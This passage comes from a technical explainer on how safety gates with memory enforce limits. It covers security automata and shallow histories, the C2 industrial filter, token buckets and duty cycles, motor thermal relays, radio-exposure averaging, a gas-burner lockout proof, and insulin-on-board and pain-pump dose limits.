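Puys and colleagues also work out what such copies require. Every command must pass through the filter, because closing a breaker by another route would leave the copy out of date. The filter must be able to undo an update, because the device may reject a command that the filter has already recorded as carried out. Some values, such as temperature and pressure, change without any command. If nobody has read them recently, the filter must treat them as unknown, and the designer must decide in advance whether an unknown value means "permit" or "refuse".

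### How much memory a rule needs

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) precisely defined a gate with memory as a security automaton. The automaton has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input. If the rule gives no next state, the automaton rejects the input and stops the program that sent it. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. This automaton needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It rejects a "send" command in the second state because the rule gives no next state for it.

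Schneider proved that gates of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that a sequence can break only at a definite point, after which it stays broken whatever happens next. An example is "the water never goes above 60 °C". The rule "the water eventually reaches 50 °C" is not a safety property, because however long the water has been cold, it might still warm up later. So a gate can prevent overheating but cannot guarantee hot water. A gate that refuses every command satisfies any safety property that holds when nothing happens.

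A gate cannot enforce some rules, even though they are safety properties, because they depend on time. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A gate can stop a program, but time keeps passing and the wait can still exceed the limit. A gate also could not enforce a rule that a patient must receive a drug at least every four hours, because refusing commands cannot supply a missing dose.

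#### The smallest memory that works

The gate can remember less than the whole trace. It must give two traces different memory states only if some continuation, meaning a sequence of further commands, should be permitted after one trace but not the other. If those traces shared a memory state, the gate would make the same decision about that continuation after both and would be wrong in one case.

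For the insulated heater, this gives the exact size of the memory. Traces can share a state only if they have the same number of pulses, because the number of pulses determines which continuations the gate should permit. After three pulses, for example, it should permit thirteen more, but after five it should permit only eleven. The count can be anything from 0 to 16, so the gate needs exactly 17 memory states. That takes five bits, since four can represent only 16 states.

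The gate must also be able to update its memory using only the stored state and the next command. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, makes this a formal requirement: if two traces lead to the same memory state, they must still do so after the same further command. Suppose a heater gate stored only whether it had permitted at least ten pulses. It would store "no" after three pulses and also after nine. One more pulse should change the stored value to "yes" only in the second case, but the gate could not tell the two cases apart.

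Schneider points out that some safety properties need unbounded memory. His example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values, since that sum may become arbitrarily large. A budget needs only a fixed number of bits to store the total if amounts come in units of a fixed size, because the gate refuses any command that would take the total over the limit. Limits on a total therefore fit Schneider's expectation that practical rules would need only modest memory.

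#### Totals and windows

A running total suits permanent damage because it never decreases. If the effect fades, the designer may want to limit the total over a recent period instead. Suppose the heat from each pulse is gone within 24 hours, so 16 pulses in any 24 hours are safe. To enforce this rule exactly, the gate stores the times of the last 16 permitted pulses and refuses another until the oldest is 24 hours old.

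An approximate window needs less memory. The gate divides time into blocks, keeps one counter for each, and adds up the current block and enough earlier ones to cover at least 24 hours. Each pulse counts until its whole block expires, which may take slightly more than 24 hours, so the gate may refuse a pulse that the exact rule would permit, but never the reverse. A single counter reset every midnight would err on the dangerous side, because the gate could permit 16 pulses just before midnight and 16 just after.

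The table compares these memories for a heater whose pulses start on a ten-second clock. The sizes leave out the clock itself.

| What the gate stores | Size | Compared with "16 in any 24 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 5 bits | Refuses for good after 16 pulses |
| 7 four-hour counters | 35 bits | May refuse for up to 4 hours too long |
| 25 one-hour counters | 125 bits | May refuse for up to 1 hour too long |
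| Times of the last 16 pulses | 224 bits | Exact |

A token bucket, a budget that refills at a steady rate, needs only one number and a clock, but it enforces a somewhat different rule.

Even the largest memory in the table is tiny, because all the pulses are the same size. If the amounts vary, the gate has to store each amount with its time, and many small commands may fit into one window. David Basin and colleagues at ETH Zurich have studied such rules for computer monitors that check logs. They extended a formal language for rules about events in time so that it can also express sums and averages. In one of their examples, no customer may withdraw more than 10,000 dollars in total within 31 days. For a gate that receives a request to withdraw an amount *a* at time *t*, the rule becomes

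a + (sum of all aᵢ with t − 31 days < tᵢ ≤ t) ≤ 10,000,

where aᵢ and tᵢ are the amounts and times of that customer's earlier withdrawals. The sum has to include the amount requested. A monitor that checks a log can report a violation after the money has gone, but a gate has to calculate what the total *would* be.

If customers can withdraw as little as one cent, a single customer could make the gate store a million entries without breaking the rule. A minimum withdrawal of ten dollars reduces this to a thousand. Puys and colleagues treat this as a security problem because an attacker who can exhaust a filter's memory or slow it down can disable it. Their filter therefore has fixed limits on memory and on time per message. The worst-case time is the total time for all the comparisons in its rules. Their 2016 language had no rules about time, but they planned to add limits such as ten "read"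 commands per minute, which would require storing only ten times.

#### Remembering which commands occurred, but not how often

Some gates record which kinds of command they have permitted but not how many of each. Fong calls such a record a shallow history. When the gate permits a command, it adds that command to a set, unless the command is already there.

For several well-known security rules, the gate needs to remember only which commands it has allowed, not their order or how many times each was run. Under the "Chinese Wall" rule, for example, a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's, so the gate must remember which files the consultant has opened.

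A shallow history can't count the heater's pulses. The set is empty before the first pulse, contains "pulse" afterwards, and doesn't change after the second. If the gate permits the second pulse, it must also permit every later one, because the command and the memory are the same each time. A gate of this kind can therefore permit only no pulses, one pulse or an unlimited number. This follows directly from Fong's definition, although his own proof concerns order. He shows that if the gate permits the sequences *abcd* and *badc*, it must also permit *abdc* and *bacd*, because *ab* and *ba* produce the same set.

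Fong mentions one way around the limit, which is to number each command by its position in the sequence. This makes "pulse 1" and "pulse 2" different entries, and the set can support any rule that a security automaton can enforce. But the set is then a complete trace, and it grows with every command. A gate that "keeps a history" can therefore be very weak or very powerful, so a buyer should ask exactly what it stores.

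#### Several gates

A designer can also put several gates in a row, each with its own memory. Schneider shows that the combination enforces all the gates' rules, and he recommends building complex policies from simple ones, with a separate gate for each component where possible. Separate gates work well when each rule concerns one component, but they fail for the two heaters in the same water because the limit that matters is on the sum of their pulses.

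The designer could allow each heater eight pulses. That is safe, but heater A's gate will refuse a ninth pulse even if heater B has never been on. This is the B / N problem again, with the budget divided among gates instead of commands. To use the whole budget, the gates need a shared counter or a thermometer in the water.

### C2, a gate for physical devices

In 2013, Stephen McLaughlin presented C2, a gate with a memory that he built for industrial machinery. In many plants, an attacker who takes over one computer or user account can operate the machines freely. In *CPS:Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage*, he set out to reduce what operators and embedded controllers are allowed to do, so that a break-in gives the attacker less power.

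C2 checks commands from the controller before they reach motors, valves and other devices. Its policies describe permitted sequences of operations in a notation similar to regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. An ordinary regular expression can describe "open, then close, then open again" or "at most 16 pulses", and a gate can check it with a fixed number of memory states. Such an expression cannot compare two totals that may both grow without limit. Choosing the patterns is harder. As McLaughlin notes, safe use of a device depends on its mechanical limits and on what nearby devices are doing, so the policy writer has to understand the plant.

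McLaughlin also asked what should happen when a command breaks the policy. Schneider's automaton stops the program that sent it, which is acceptable for most software. The filter of Puys and colleagues logs the command and closes the channel it came through until someone resets it. That keeps an attacker out, but it would also stop an operator from correcting a small mistake through the same channel. In a chemical plant, the next command might be the one that turns on the cooling. C2 instead takes measures to ensure that refusing a legitimate but slightly wrong command does not itself cause unsafe behaviour.

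McLaughlin tested C2 on six representative control systems. The policy checks added less than 3.5 per cent overhead, and C2 introduced no new unsafe behaviour. The results suggest that a gate with a memory can be fast enough for industrial use. They are weaker evidence of how much harm it would prevent, because that depends on the policies and because six systems are a small sample of the machinery in use.

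Cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle to adoption. Two years later, *Blocking unsafe behaviors in control systems through static and dynamic policy enforcement* (McLaughlin, 2015) reported that modern control systems still did not use policy enforcement effectively. In many of them, a single password gave most or all privileges.

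## How do rate and duty-cycle limits work?

A rate limit caps how much a device may do in any given period, and a duty-cycle limit caps the fraction of time it may be switched on. Both suit effects that fade between commands, as when heat or gas escapes. Suppose the heater's vessel now loses 5 W for every degree the water is above room temperature, which stays at 20 °C. The element still delivers 1 kW to 1 kg of water, and the water must still not exceed 60 °C.

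### Fixed windows

The simplest rate limit counts commands and resets the count at set times. Suppose the gate allows ten ten-second pulses in every clock hour. Ten pulses back to back warm the water by about 22 °C, and nearly all of that heat is gone an hour later. But a sender can use one allowance just before the reset and another just after, as with the counter that reset every midnight. Those twenty pulses, sent in less than four minutes, bring the water to about 62 °C.

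Limits on web requests have the same problem. Appwrite, a software company, points out that a fixed-window limit of 100 requests per minute can let through 200 within a couple of seconds. It still recommends fixed windows as coarse safeguards where a burst at the boundary does not matter, such as against a runaway script. A designer can also set the limit low enough to allow for the burst. If the heater's limit were nine pulses an hour, the worst burst would be eighteen pulses, and the water would peak at about 59 °C.

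Kong's *Rate limiting window types*, a guide to software that manages web traffic, instead recommends a sliding window, which is the software's default. The earlier limit of 16 pulses in any 24 hours also uses a sliding window.

### Token buckets

A token bucket allows short bursts but enforces a slower rate over the long run. It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts with *s* tokens and can never hold more.
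2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate *r*. Any that arrive when the bucket is full are lost.
3. When a command arrives, the gate compares its cost with the number of tokens in the bucket.
4. If there are enough tokens, the gate removes that number and permits the command. If not, it refuses the command and removes nothing.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives this rule for data packets, where each packet uses a number of tokens equal to its size. For the heater, each pulse can use one token.

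The rule limits every interval, whenever it begins. At the start of an interval of length *t*, the bucket holds at most *s* tokens, and at most *rt* more arrive before the end. The gate can't remove tokens that aren't there, so the commands it permits in that interval cost at most

s + rt.

*Tspecs and Flowspecs* describes how internet senders declare their traffic. A sender gives the same guarantee about the data it will send in any period.

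With a capacity of ten and a refill of ten per hour, the bucket can still permit twenty pulses in an hour. But after the first ten, it permits only one every six minutes, so the water has time to cool. A designer who wants no more than ten pulses in any hour could set both the capacity and the hourly refill to five, or use a sliding window.

Tokens also arrive during a burst, so a burst can last longer than the bucket's capacity alone would allow. If a device uses *M* tokens per second at full speed, a full bucket of *s* tokens that refills at *r* tokens per second lets it run for *s* / (*M* − *r*) seconds, as the Tor Project's *Network background* calculates for network traffic. For example, if one token allows one second of heating, the bucket holds 60, and a new token arrives every five seconds, the heater can run for 60 / (1 − 0.2) = 75 seconds.

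#### Choosing the two numbers

Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains why the company used sliding windows instead of a leaky bucket, a close relative of the token bucket. One reason was that the average rate and burst size are not always easy to tune. For the heater, both can be chosen using a rule from physics.

The water takes 4,190 J to warm by one degree and loses 5 W for each degree it is above room temperature. Dividing 4,190 by 5 gives the time constant, τ = 838 seconds. With the heater off, the difference between the water and room temperatures falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in that time.

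Let *h* be the heat in the water above room temperature, measured in pulses, and let *b* be the number of tokens in the bucket. When the gate permits a pulse, *b* falls by one and *h* rises by at most one, so h + b does not increase. Between pulses, the bucket gains at most *r* per second while the water loses h / τ. If h + b ever reached s + rτ, then *h* would be at least rτ, because *b* is never more than *s*. The water would then lose heat at least as fast as the bucket filled, and the sum could rise no further. If the water starts at room temperature, it follows that

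h ≤ s + rτ

at all times, whatever pattern of pulses the sender chooses. The 40 °C margin is worth 16.76 pulses. With a capacity of one pulse, the gate can therefore safely add a token every 54 seconds. With a capacity of ten, it can add one only every 125 seconds.

### An average does not limit the peak

Suppose the heater is on for ten seconds in every fifty, a duty cycle of 20 per cent. Its average power is 200 W. At 5 W per degree, the water loses 200 W when it is 40 °C warmer than the room, so its average temperature settles at 60 °C. A designer might conclude this cycle just meets the limit.

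But the water warms during each pulse and cools afterwards, so it must spend part of each cycle above its average. Let *P* be its excess over room temperature at the end of a pulse, once the cycle has settled, and *Q* its excess forty seconds later, just before the next pulse. While the heater is off, the excess shrinks exponentially:

Q = P × e^(−40/838).

While the heater is on, the excess moves towards 1,000 / 5 = 200 °C, the level at which the loss would equal the full power if the water could not boil:

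P = 200 − (200 − Q) × e^(−10/838).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

P = 200 × (1 − e^(−10/838)) / (1 − e^(−50/838)) ≈ 41.0.

The water therefore swings between about 59 and 61 °C, and breaks the limit once per cycle. The peak gets worse as the cycle gets longer, even though the duty cycle and the average power stay the same:

| Time on | Length of cycle | Highest water temperature |
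|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 s | 60.1 °C |
| 10 s | 50 s | 61.0 °C |
| 100 s | 500 s | 70.1 °C |
| 1,000 s | 5,000 s | Boils after about 7 minutes |

A rule that only caps on-time at 20 per cent permits all four. Limiting the average controls the peak only if the averaging period is much shorter than the time constant and the designer leaves some margin. One ten-second pulse every 52 seconds would keep the water below 60 °C. The token-bucket formula gives 54 seconds because it treats the heat of each pulse as arriving all at once.

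### Motors

Manufacturers of electric motors state how long a cycle lasts. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Rotating electrical machines* (2022) defines ten types of duty, S1 to S10. S1 is continuous running. "S2 60 min" means an hour of running, followed by a rest long enough for the motor to cool to within two degrees of its coolant. "S3 25 %" means that the motor runs for a quarter of each cycle. The cycle lasts ten minutes unless the rating specifies another length, so the motor runs for two and a half minutes and rests for seven and a half. S4 also accounts for the heat from starting, and S5 adds electric braking. The 2026 edition keeps all ten types.

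A rating does not stop anyone from running the motor differently. The standard makes the buyer responsible for declaring the duty, but the operator may not keep to it later. Large motors therefore often have a protective relay, which measures the current and disconnects the motor before its windings overheat.

#### Calculating temperature from current

Zocholl and Benmouyal (2012), in *Using Thermal Limit Curves to Define Thermal Models of Induction Motors*, derive the relay's calculation from a resistor heating a litre of water. Electrical heating is proportional to the square of the current. Let *i* be the current as a multiple of the largest current that the motor can carry indefinitely, and let θ be the temperature rise as a fraction of the largest permissible rise. Then

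dθ/dt = (i² − θ) / τ,

where τ is the motor's time constant. The relay disconnects the motor, or "trips", when θ reaches 1.

If a cold motor carries a constant current, the solution is θ = i² × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). Setting θ to 1 gives the time before the relay trips:

t = τ × ln(i² / (i² − 1)).

At *i* = 2, this is τ × ln(4/3), or about 0.29τ. If *i* is 1 or less, the relay never trips.

A motor that starts at a temperature rise of θ₀ has less margin to use up, and its time to trip is

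t = τ × ln((i² − θ₀) / (i² − 1)).

If the motor has been running at *i* = 0.8 for hours, θ₀ is 0.64. A current twice the largest sustainable value then trips the relay after only 0.11τ, so the same overload is safe for less than half as long as in a cold motor.

Zocholl and Benmouyal fitted the equation to a 400-horsepower motor with a time constant of 1,370 seconds. The motor can carry 1.15 times its rated current indefinitely. At twice the rated current, its windings reach their limit in 279 seconds if they start at 114 °C, and in 223 seconds if they start at 130 °C. The equation gives about 550 seconds if they start at a room temperature of 25 °C.

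The relay does not need a record of past currents. In Zocholl (2005), in *Understanding Service Factor, Thermal Models, and Overloads*, the update at each time step Δt amounts to

new θ = old θ + (i² − old θ) × Δt / τ.

One stored number stands in for a thermometer in the windings.

#### What a cruder relay gets wrong

An overcurrent relay can also keep a running tally, but it may not match the motor's temperature. Zocholl and Benmouyal simulated a current that alternated every ten minutes between 1.4 and 0.4 times the rated value. The average heating was 80 per cent of the level that trips the relay. The overcurrent relay tripped even though the motor was not overheating, while the thermal model let the motor run.

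By the thermal equation, this load's heating peaks at about 95 per cent of the trip level. If the current alternated every twenty minutes instead, the peaks would reach 108 per cent with the same average heating, so the average would not have been enough to judge this load either.

The opposite mistake, keeping no record of earlier heating, can burn out the motor. Schneider Electric's *Overload or Thermal Protection (ANSI 49)* warns that electronic protection without a thermal memory does not guard against repeated faults, because each overload is too short to trip it.

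Another common rule limits the number of motor starts, because starting a motor takes a large current. According to *Motor Thermal Capacity Used* (2018), many motors are rated for two consecutive cold starts, or one hot start, per hour. The second "cold" start actually begins warm, because the first has heated the motor. The rating also assumes that each start succeeds. If the rotor jams and the relay trips, the windings are already at their thermal limit, and the motor has to cool before another start. A simple counter would permit the second start immediately.

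#### Locking the motor out

A relay with a thermal model can instead keep the motor off until it has cooled enough for another start. *Keep on Running* (Payne, Miguel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to choose the threshold. For one 300-horsepower pump, a normal start uses about 30 per cent of the rotor's thermal capacity, so the relay permits three starts in a row from cold. The lockout lasts about 19 minutes if an overload has heated the stator, the motor's stationary part, to its limit, and about 110 minutes if a jam has heated the rotor to its limit.

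In another case, a 2,000 kW motor carried about twice its normal load for ten minutes before its relay tripped. The relay then blocked a restart for about 53 minutes. The operators usually waited eight minutes after a normal stop, so they suspected that the relay was set wrongly. Payne and colleagues, who work for an oil company and a relay manufacturer, concluded that the settings were appropriate. A fixed lockout of eight minutes would have let the operators restart the motor while it was still too hot.

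The calculation depends on accurate time constants. Many motors cool more slowly when stopped, because the fan stops too. For a 500-horsepower air compressor, Payne and colleagues found a time constant of about 50 minutes while running, but 267 minutes after a stop when they fitted a single cooling rate. A relay that used 50 minutes for both would permit restarts much too early. Payne and colleagues also cite studies in which the heating of the windings follows four time constants, but they consider one for heating and one or two for cooling to be enough, because a more accurate model would be too hard to set up.

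### Radio exposure

Radio waves warm the body, and limits on this exposure also use averages. The 2020 guidelines from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) set the public limit for the whole body at 0.08 watts per kilogram, averaged over 30 minutes. For any ten grams of tissue in the head or torso, at frequencies up to 6 GHz, the limit is 2 watts per kilogram averaged over six minutes, which is close to the time constant of local heating. This local limit is a tenth of the exposure that ICNIRP treats as potentially harmful, so briefly exceeding it would not necessarily hurt anyone.

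ICNIRP requires every averaging interval to comply, which rules out the boundary trick that defeats a fixed window. But an average alone would still let a transmitter deliver six minutes' worth of energy, 720 joules per kilogram, in one second. Tissue has no time to spread the heat of such a burst, and hot spots can form. Between 400 MHz and 6 GHz, ICNIRP therefore also limits the energy delivered to the head and torso in any *t* seconds, for *t* below 360, to

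720 × (0.05 + 0.95 × √(t / 360)) joules per kilogram.

For one second, this is about 72 joules per kilogram, a tenth of the six-minute amount. Below 400 MHz, ICNIRP sets no separate limit on bursts because the waves penetrate so deeply that the energy allowed in six minutes can't overheat the tissue, whatever the pattern of pulses.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), America's radio regulator, also uses time-averaged limits, with its own values. Some phones can transmit strongly for a short part of the averaging window, for example to reach a distant mast, and then reduce their power to keep the average within the limit.

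Suppose a phone at full power exposes the user's head to 4 watts per kilogram. Under ICNIRP's six-minute average alone, it could transmit at full power for three minutes and then stop transmitting for three. Under the stricter limit on bursts, a phone that had not been transmitting beforehand would have to reduce its power after about 98 seconds.

### A gas burner with two simple rules

The heater and the motor both required calculating temperature, but sometimes a gate can enforce a limit on every long interval without calculating the accumulated quantity. The standard example is a gas burner, which leaks unburned gas briefly before it lights, and again if the flame goes out before the valve closes.

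Researchers in an early study of this burner identified a requirement that the formal languages of the time could not express, because it concerned the total time spent leaking. Zhou, Hoare and Ravn (1991) introduced a logic for such requirements in *A Calculus of Durations*. In *Duration Calculus*, Hansen and Zhou state the burner's requirement that gas may leak for at most one twentieth of any interval lasting at least 60 seconds. They assume that ordinary ventilation can then prevent a dangerous build-up. The requirement exempts shorter intervals because any leak would otherwise violate it immediately.

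The design uses two rules:

- The burner detects and stops every leak within one second.
- After a leak, it refuses to switch the gas on for 30 seconds.

Hansen and Zhou say that a designer should prove that these rules imply the requirement before building anything. The proof is short. Take any interval of *L* seconds that contains *n* leaks, with a total leakage of *x* seconds. Each leak lasts at most one second, so *n* is at least *x*. Between the leaks there are *n* − 1 gaps of at least 30 seconds each. The interval must be long enough to contain all the leaks and gaps, so

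L ≥ x + 30 × (n − 1) ≥ x + 30 × (x − 1) = 31x − 30.

Rearranging gives x ≤ (L + 30) / 31, which is less than

L / 31 + 1.

This is below L / 20 whenever *L* is more than about 56.4 seconds, so every interval of 60 seconds or more meets the requirement. An interval without leaks meets it trivially.

The bound has the same form as the token bucket's s + rt, with a capacity of one second of leakage and a refill of one second every 31 seconds. The burner can enforce this bound with just a lockout timer and a detector that closes the valve, without a token bucket.

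The worst case among the longer intervals is three leaks in 63 seconds, or one part in 21. Two leaks can also occur within 32 seconds, which is one part in 16, but the requirement does not apply to intervals that short. A lockout of 26 seconds would also have been enough, so the design has a little margin in the lockout time. It has less margin for slow detection. If each leak could last two seconds, gas could leak for four seconds in one minute, and the requirement allows only three.

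The guarantee therefore depends on a sensor as well as a gate, because the gate can block a command to open the valve but can't prevent the flame from going out.

### Harm within the permitted rate

All these limits rely on the effect fading. In the perfectly insulated vessel, τ is infinite, so s + rτ is infinite for any refill rate r above zero, and no such rate is safe.

Motors have the same problem with their insulation, which ages as they run. IEC's S10 duty type, for motors that run at several steady loads, includes an estimate of the insulation's life relative to continuous running at the rated load. In the standard's example, the motor spends 40 per cent of its time at a 10 per cent overload, and its insulation has 60 per cent of the normal life expectancy. The θ in a relay falls when the motor cools, so it doesn't record this ageing.

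A rate limit can also leave the timing of commands to the sender. Suppose a structure swings once every two seconds and a token bucket permits one push every two seconds. The sender can push in step with every swing. If the designer halves the permitted rate, the sender can still push in step with every other swing.

Fixed windows can even cause commands to arrive together. Appwrite notes that when every count resets at once, clients that retry on a timer tend to send their requests just afterwards. If the gates on a thousand heaters all reset on the hour, the heaters waiting for a new allowance may switch on together and suddenly draw a megawatt from the grid, although each is within its own limit.

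## How do devices limit a total dose or total wear?

Devices keep a running estimate of the accumulated quantity, such as the insulin still active in a patient's body or the fatigue in a metal part, and check each new command against the amount still allowed.

### Insulin on board

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Many wear a pump that delivers a slow background flow, plus larger single doses for meals or to correct high blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which is blood glucose so low that it impairs the brain.

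Insulin injected under the skin acts for hours, so glucose may still be high an hour after a dose. A person who then takes another reasonable dose, and later another, can end up with several doses acting at once, which clinicians call insulin stacking.

To prevent repeated doses from adding up to a harmful total, insulin pumps estimate "insulin on board", the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. The Omnipod DASH pump assumes that each dose wears off at a constant rate. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* (2018), by its makers, Ly, Layne and colleagues, gives the example of a 10-unit dose with a duration of four hours, which leaves 5 units on board after two hours.

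Now suppose that someone takes four doses of 3 units, an hour apart. Just after the last dose, the insulin on board is

3 + 2.25 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 7.5 units.

If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 30 mg/dL, the active insulin can lower it by a further 225 mg/dL. Without more food, a glucose level of 250 mg/dL would fall towards 25 mg/dL, and hypoglycaemia begins at about 60 mg/dL. Yet each dose was far below the Omnipod's single-dose limit, which users can set as high as 30 units.

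A fifth dose an hour later would leave the total at 7.5 units, because the first would have worn off. But with a dose every half-hour, the total would level off at 13.5 units.

The pump subtracts the insulin on board from any correction dose it suggests. If the glucose reading an hour after the first dose again calls for 3 units, the pump suggests only 0.75, because 2.25 units are still active.

#### A limit on an automatic controller

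A person can apply this subtraction a few times a day, but an automatic controller may change the dose every few minutes. Ellingsen, Dassau and colleagues (2009), in *Safety constraints in an artificial pancreatic beta cell*, added an insulin-on-board limit to a controller that sets the insulin rate from predictions of the patient's glucose. In simulations, hypoglycaemia occurred in 50 per cent of runs without the limit and 10 per cent with it.

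Ellingsen (2008), in *Safety constraints in an artificial β-cell*, a master's thesis on the same approach, explains the calculation. Every five minutes, the program works out the most insulin it may deliver in the next five minutes, including the background flow:

insulin needed to correct high glucose + insulin needed for meals − insulin on board.

If the result is less than the background flow, the background flow becomes the maximum. The two "needed" amounts come from numbers doctors already use: how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose, and how much insulin the patient needs per gram of carbohydrate.

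The thesis used ten simulated adults. The controller relied on a model of one adult to treat another, in all 100 combinations, so its predictions were usually somewhat wrong. Each simulation covered one day with three meals, which the controller knew about. These were the results with a constant glucose target:

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with glucose below 60 mg/dL | 52 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
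| Share of time below 60 mg/dL | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Simulations with glucose above 180 mg/dL | 11 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| Share of time above 180 mg/dL | 0.5% | 2.4% |

When the controller had no information about meals, the limit reduced the number of simulations with hypoglycaemia from 90 to 16. Nine of the ten remaining cases in the table came from one simulated patient, whose settings were probably too aggressive. The limit depends on those settings, so it can allow too large a dose when they are too aggressive.

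The table also shows that the limit made high glucose more common, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. In a smaller test, each of the ten adults had a controller model fitted to their own data. The limit cut the number with hypoglycaemia from six to two, but the four who had avoided it without the limit spent more time with high glucose.

Some of the doses that the limit blocked would have done no harm. With an accurate model, the controller without the limit gave several times the usual insulin for each meal, then cut the background flow for hours to compensate. Glucose never rose above 158 mg/dL or fell dangerously low. The limit blocks this strategy because it counts the insulin already given but not the reduction planned for later. Ellingsen thought no doctor would approve such large doses, and if the pump's model were wrong, the later reduction might not be enough.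 Brief high glucose is less urgent than hypoglycaemia, so the limit seems worthwhile even though it blocks some harmless doses. All of this evidence comes from simulated patients.

#### Limits in current pumps

Pumps on sale today also limit the total dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ Alerts on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* describes a maximum dose for any two-hour period, which may be half of the user's total daily insulin. If the pump detects for 20 consecutive minutes that it has delivered the maximum, it suspends delivery for at least five minutes.

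AndroidAPS, a free phone app that controls insulin pumps, limits insulin on board directly. The app stops giving automatic doses while its estimate of insulin on board is above a maximum that the user has chosen. According to AndroidAPS's *Key AAPS features*, the user can set this maximum no higher than 3 units for a child, 7 for a teenager, 12 for an adult, 25 for an adult with insulin resistance and 40 during pregnancy.

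Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, report CLOSE-IT, a randomised trial of AndroidAPS. After 12 weeks of practice, half of the adults stopped telling the app about their meals. Twelve weeks later, their glucose was in the target range 66 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for those who continued. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, which met the trial's standard for "not worse". This is good evidence that the whole system can work with little help from the user, but it doesn't show how much the limit on insulin on board contributed, since both groups used the same app.

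#### Settings and overrides

A pump's estimate of insulin on board depends heavily on the setting for how long insulin lasts. If the person who took four hourly doses had set this to two hours instead of four, the pump would show 4.5 units on board instead of 7.5 and would suggest larger corrections. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025) found that about 42 per cent of users had chosen a duration below four hours. Some may have good reasons, but a short duration weakens the limit even if nobody overrides it.

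No single setting is always right because a person's response to insulin keeps changing, as Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*. They propose a limit that adapts to these changes.

Users can also override the dose that a pump suggests, and sometimes need to, for example because they have eaten something they did not enter. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports how often children and teenagers on the Omnipod 5, or their families, did so in their first three months with the pump. The median was 2 to 4 per cent of doses, depending on age. A typical teenager received about five doses a day, so this is roughly one override a week. Some teenagers did so far more often, with the reported spread reaching 19 per cent. An override can also reduce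 a dose, so these rates are an upper bound on how often users exceeded the suggestion.

AndroidAPS offers a compromise by letting users raise their own maximum, but only up to the app's fixed limit for each patient type. Users select the type themselves, so an adult who falsely selects "pregnant" can raise the limit from 12 units to 40.

### Three limits on a pain pump

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief by pressing a button on a pump filled with morphine or another opioid. Too much can stop them breathing. Hospitals therefore set a dose per press, a lockout during which further presses have no effect, and a maximum for each hour or, on some pumps, every four hours. With plausible settings for morphine, the limits work as follows:

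| Limit | Setting | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose per press | 1 mg | One very large dose | Ten presses in a minute |
| Lockout | 6 minutes | A new dose before the last has taken effect | 10 mg an hour, all day |
| Hourly maximum | 6 mg | Long runs of doses at the fastest permitted rate | 6 mg an hour, even if the patient is already drowsy |

A patient who presses the button constantly receives six doses in the first half-hour and then nothing for the rest of the hour. Without the lockout, the patient could receive all 6 mg in the first minute and still be within the hourly maximum.

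#### Errors that pass all three limits

All three limits rely on the pump's figure for the drug's concentration. Suppose a pharmacist fills the pump with morphine at 5 mg per millilitre and a nurse programs it for 1 mg per millilitre. Each press then delivers 5 mg instead of 1 mg, and the patient can receive 30 mg in an hour while the pump records only 6 mg. A daily maximum would not help much, since it would use the same wrong figure. The Therac-25's record of zero dose was an error of this kind.

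Pumps can also be programmed incorrectly. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a study of 82,698 children who had surgery, in which 0.19 per cent experienced a pump-related error, most often in programming. About 63 per cent of the affected children had an adverse outcome, ranging from nausea or poor pain relief to more serious effects.

The limits also apply in the same way no matter who presses the button. A patient who has had too much morphine usually falls asleep and stops pressing, which protects against overdose even if the limits allow too much. A relative who presses for a sleeping patient removes that protection. *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* (2022) describes an analysis of 6,069 errors with these pumps, of which 460 harmed or killed a patient. Twelve of the 460 involved someone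 other than the patient pressing the button, and one patient died after a nurse pressed it.

Babies and young children can't operate a pump, so hospitals authorise a nurse or parent to do it for them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* reports a review of 10,079 children treated this way. Thirty-nine, or about one in 260, had a serious event that required resuscitation and naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids, but none died.

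#### When the pump refuses too often

A lockout that is too long leaves patients in pain. Staff can check for this by dividing the number of presses by the number of doses delivered. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* gives the ideal ratio as 1 and says a ratio above 2 may mean the settings are too restrictive. It may also mean the patient misunderstands when to press, so staff need to ask before they raise a limit. Reaching the hourly maximum is another reason to reassess the patient, according to *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (2026).

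*A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes a newer pump that also monitors the patient's pulse and blood oxygen. The pump pauses if either crosses a safety threshold and uses a longer lockout when it restarts. While both are normal, it can shorten or lengthen the lockout to suit the patient's need for pain relief. Such a pump could respond to an overdose caused by a wrong concentration or by a relative pressing the button, but only once the drug had begun to affect the patient, so it still needs the ordinary limits.

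### Exposure limits at work

Workplaces combine limits in much the same way. FEMA's *Occupational Exposure Limits* lists three limits for chemicals in the air: a ceiling the concentration should never exceed, a limit on its average over 15 minutes, and a limit on its average over an eight- to ten-hour shift. A substance may have one or more of them. The ceiling and the 15-minute limit are for substances that do harm quickly.

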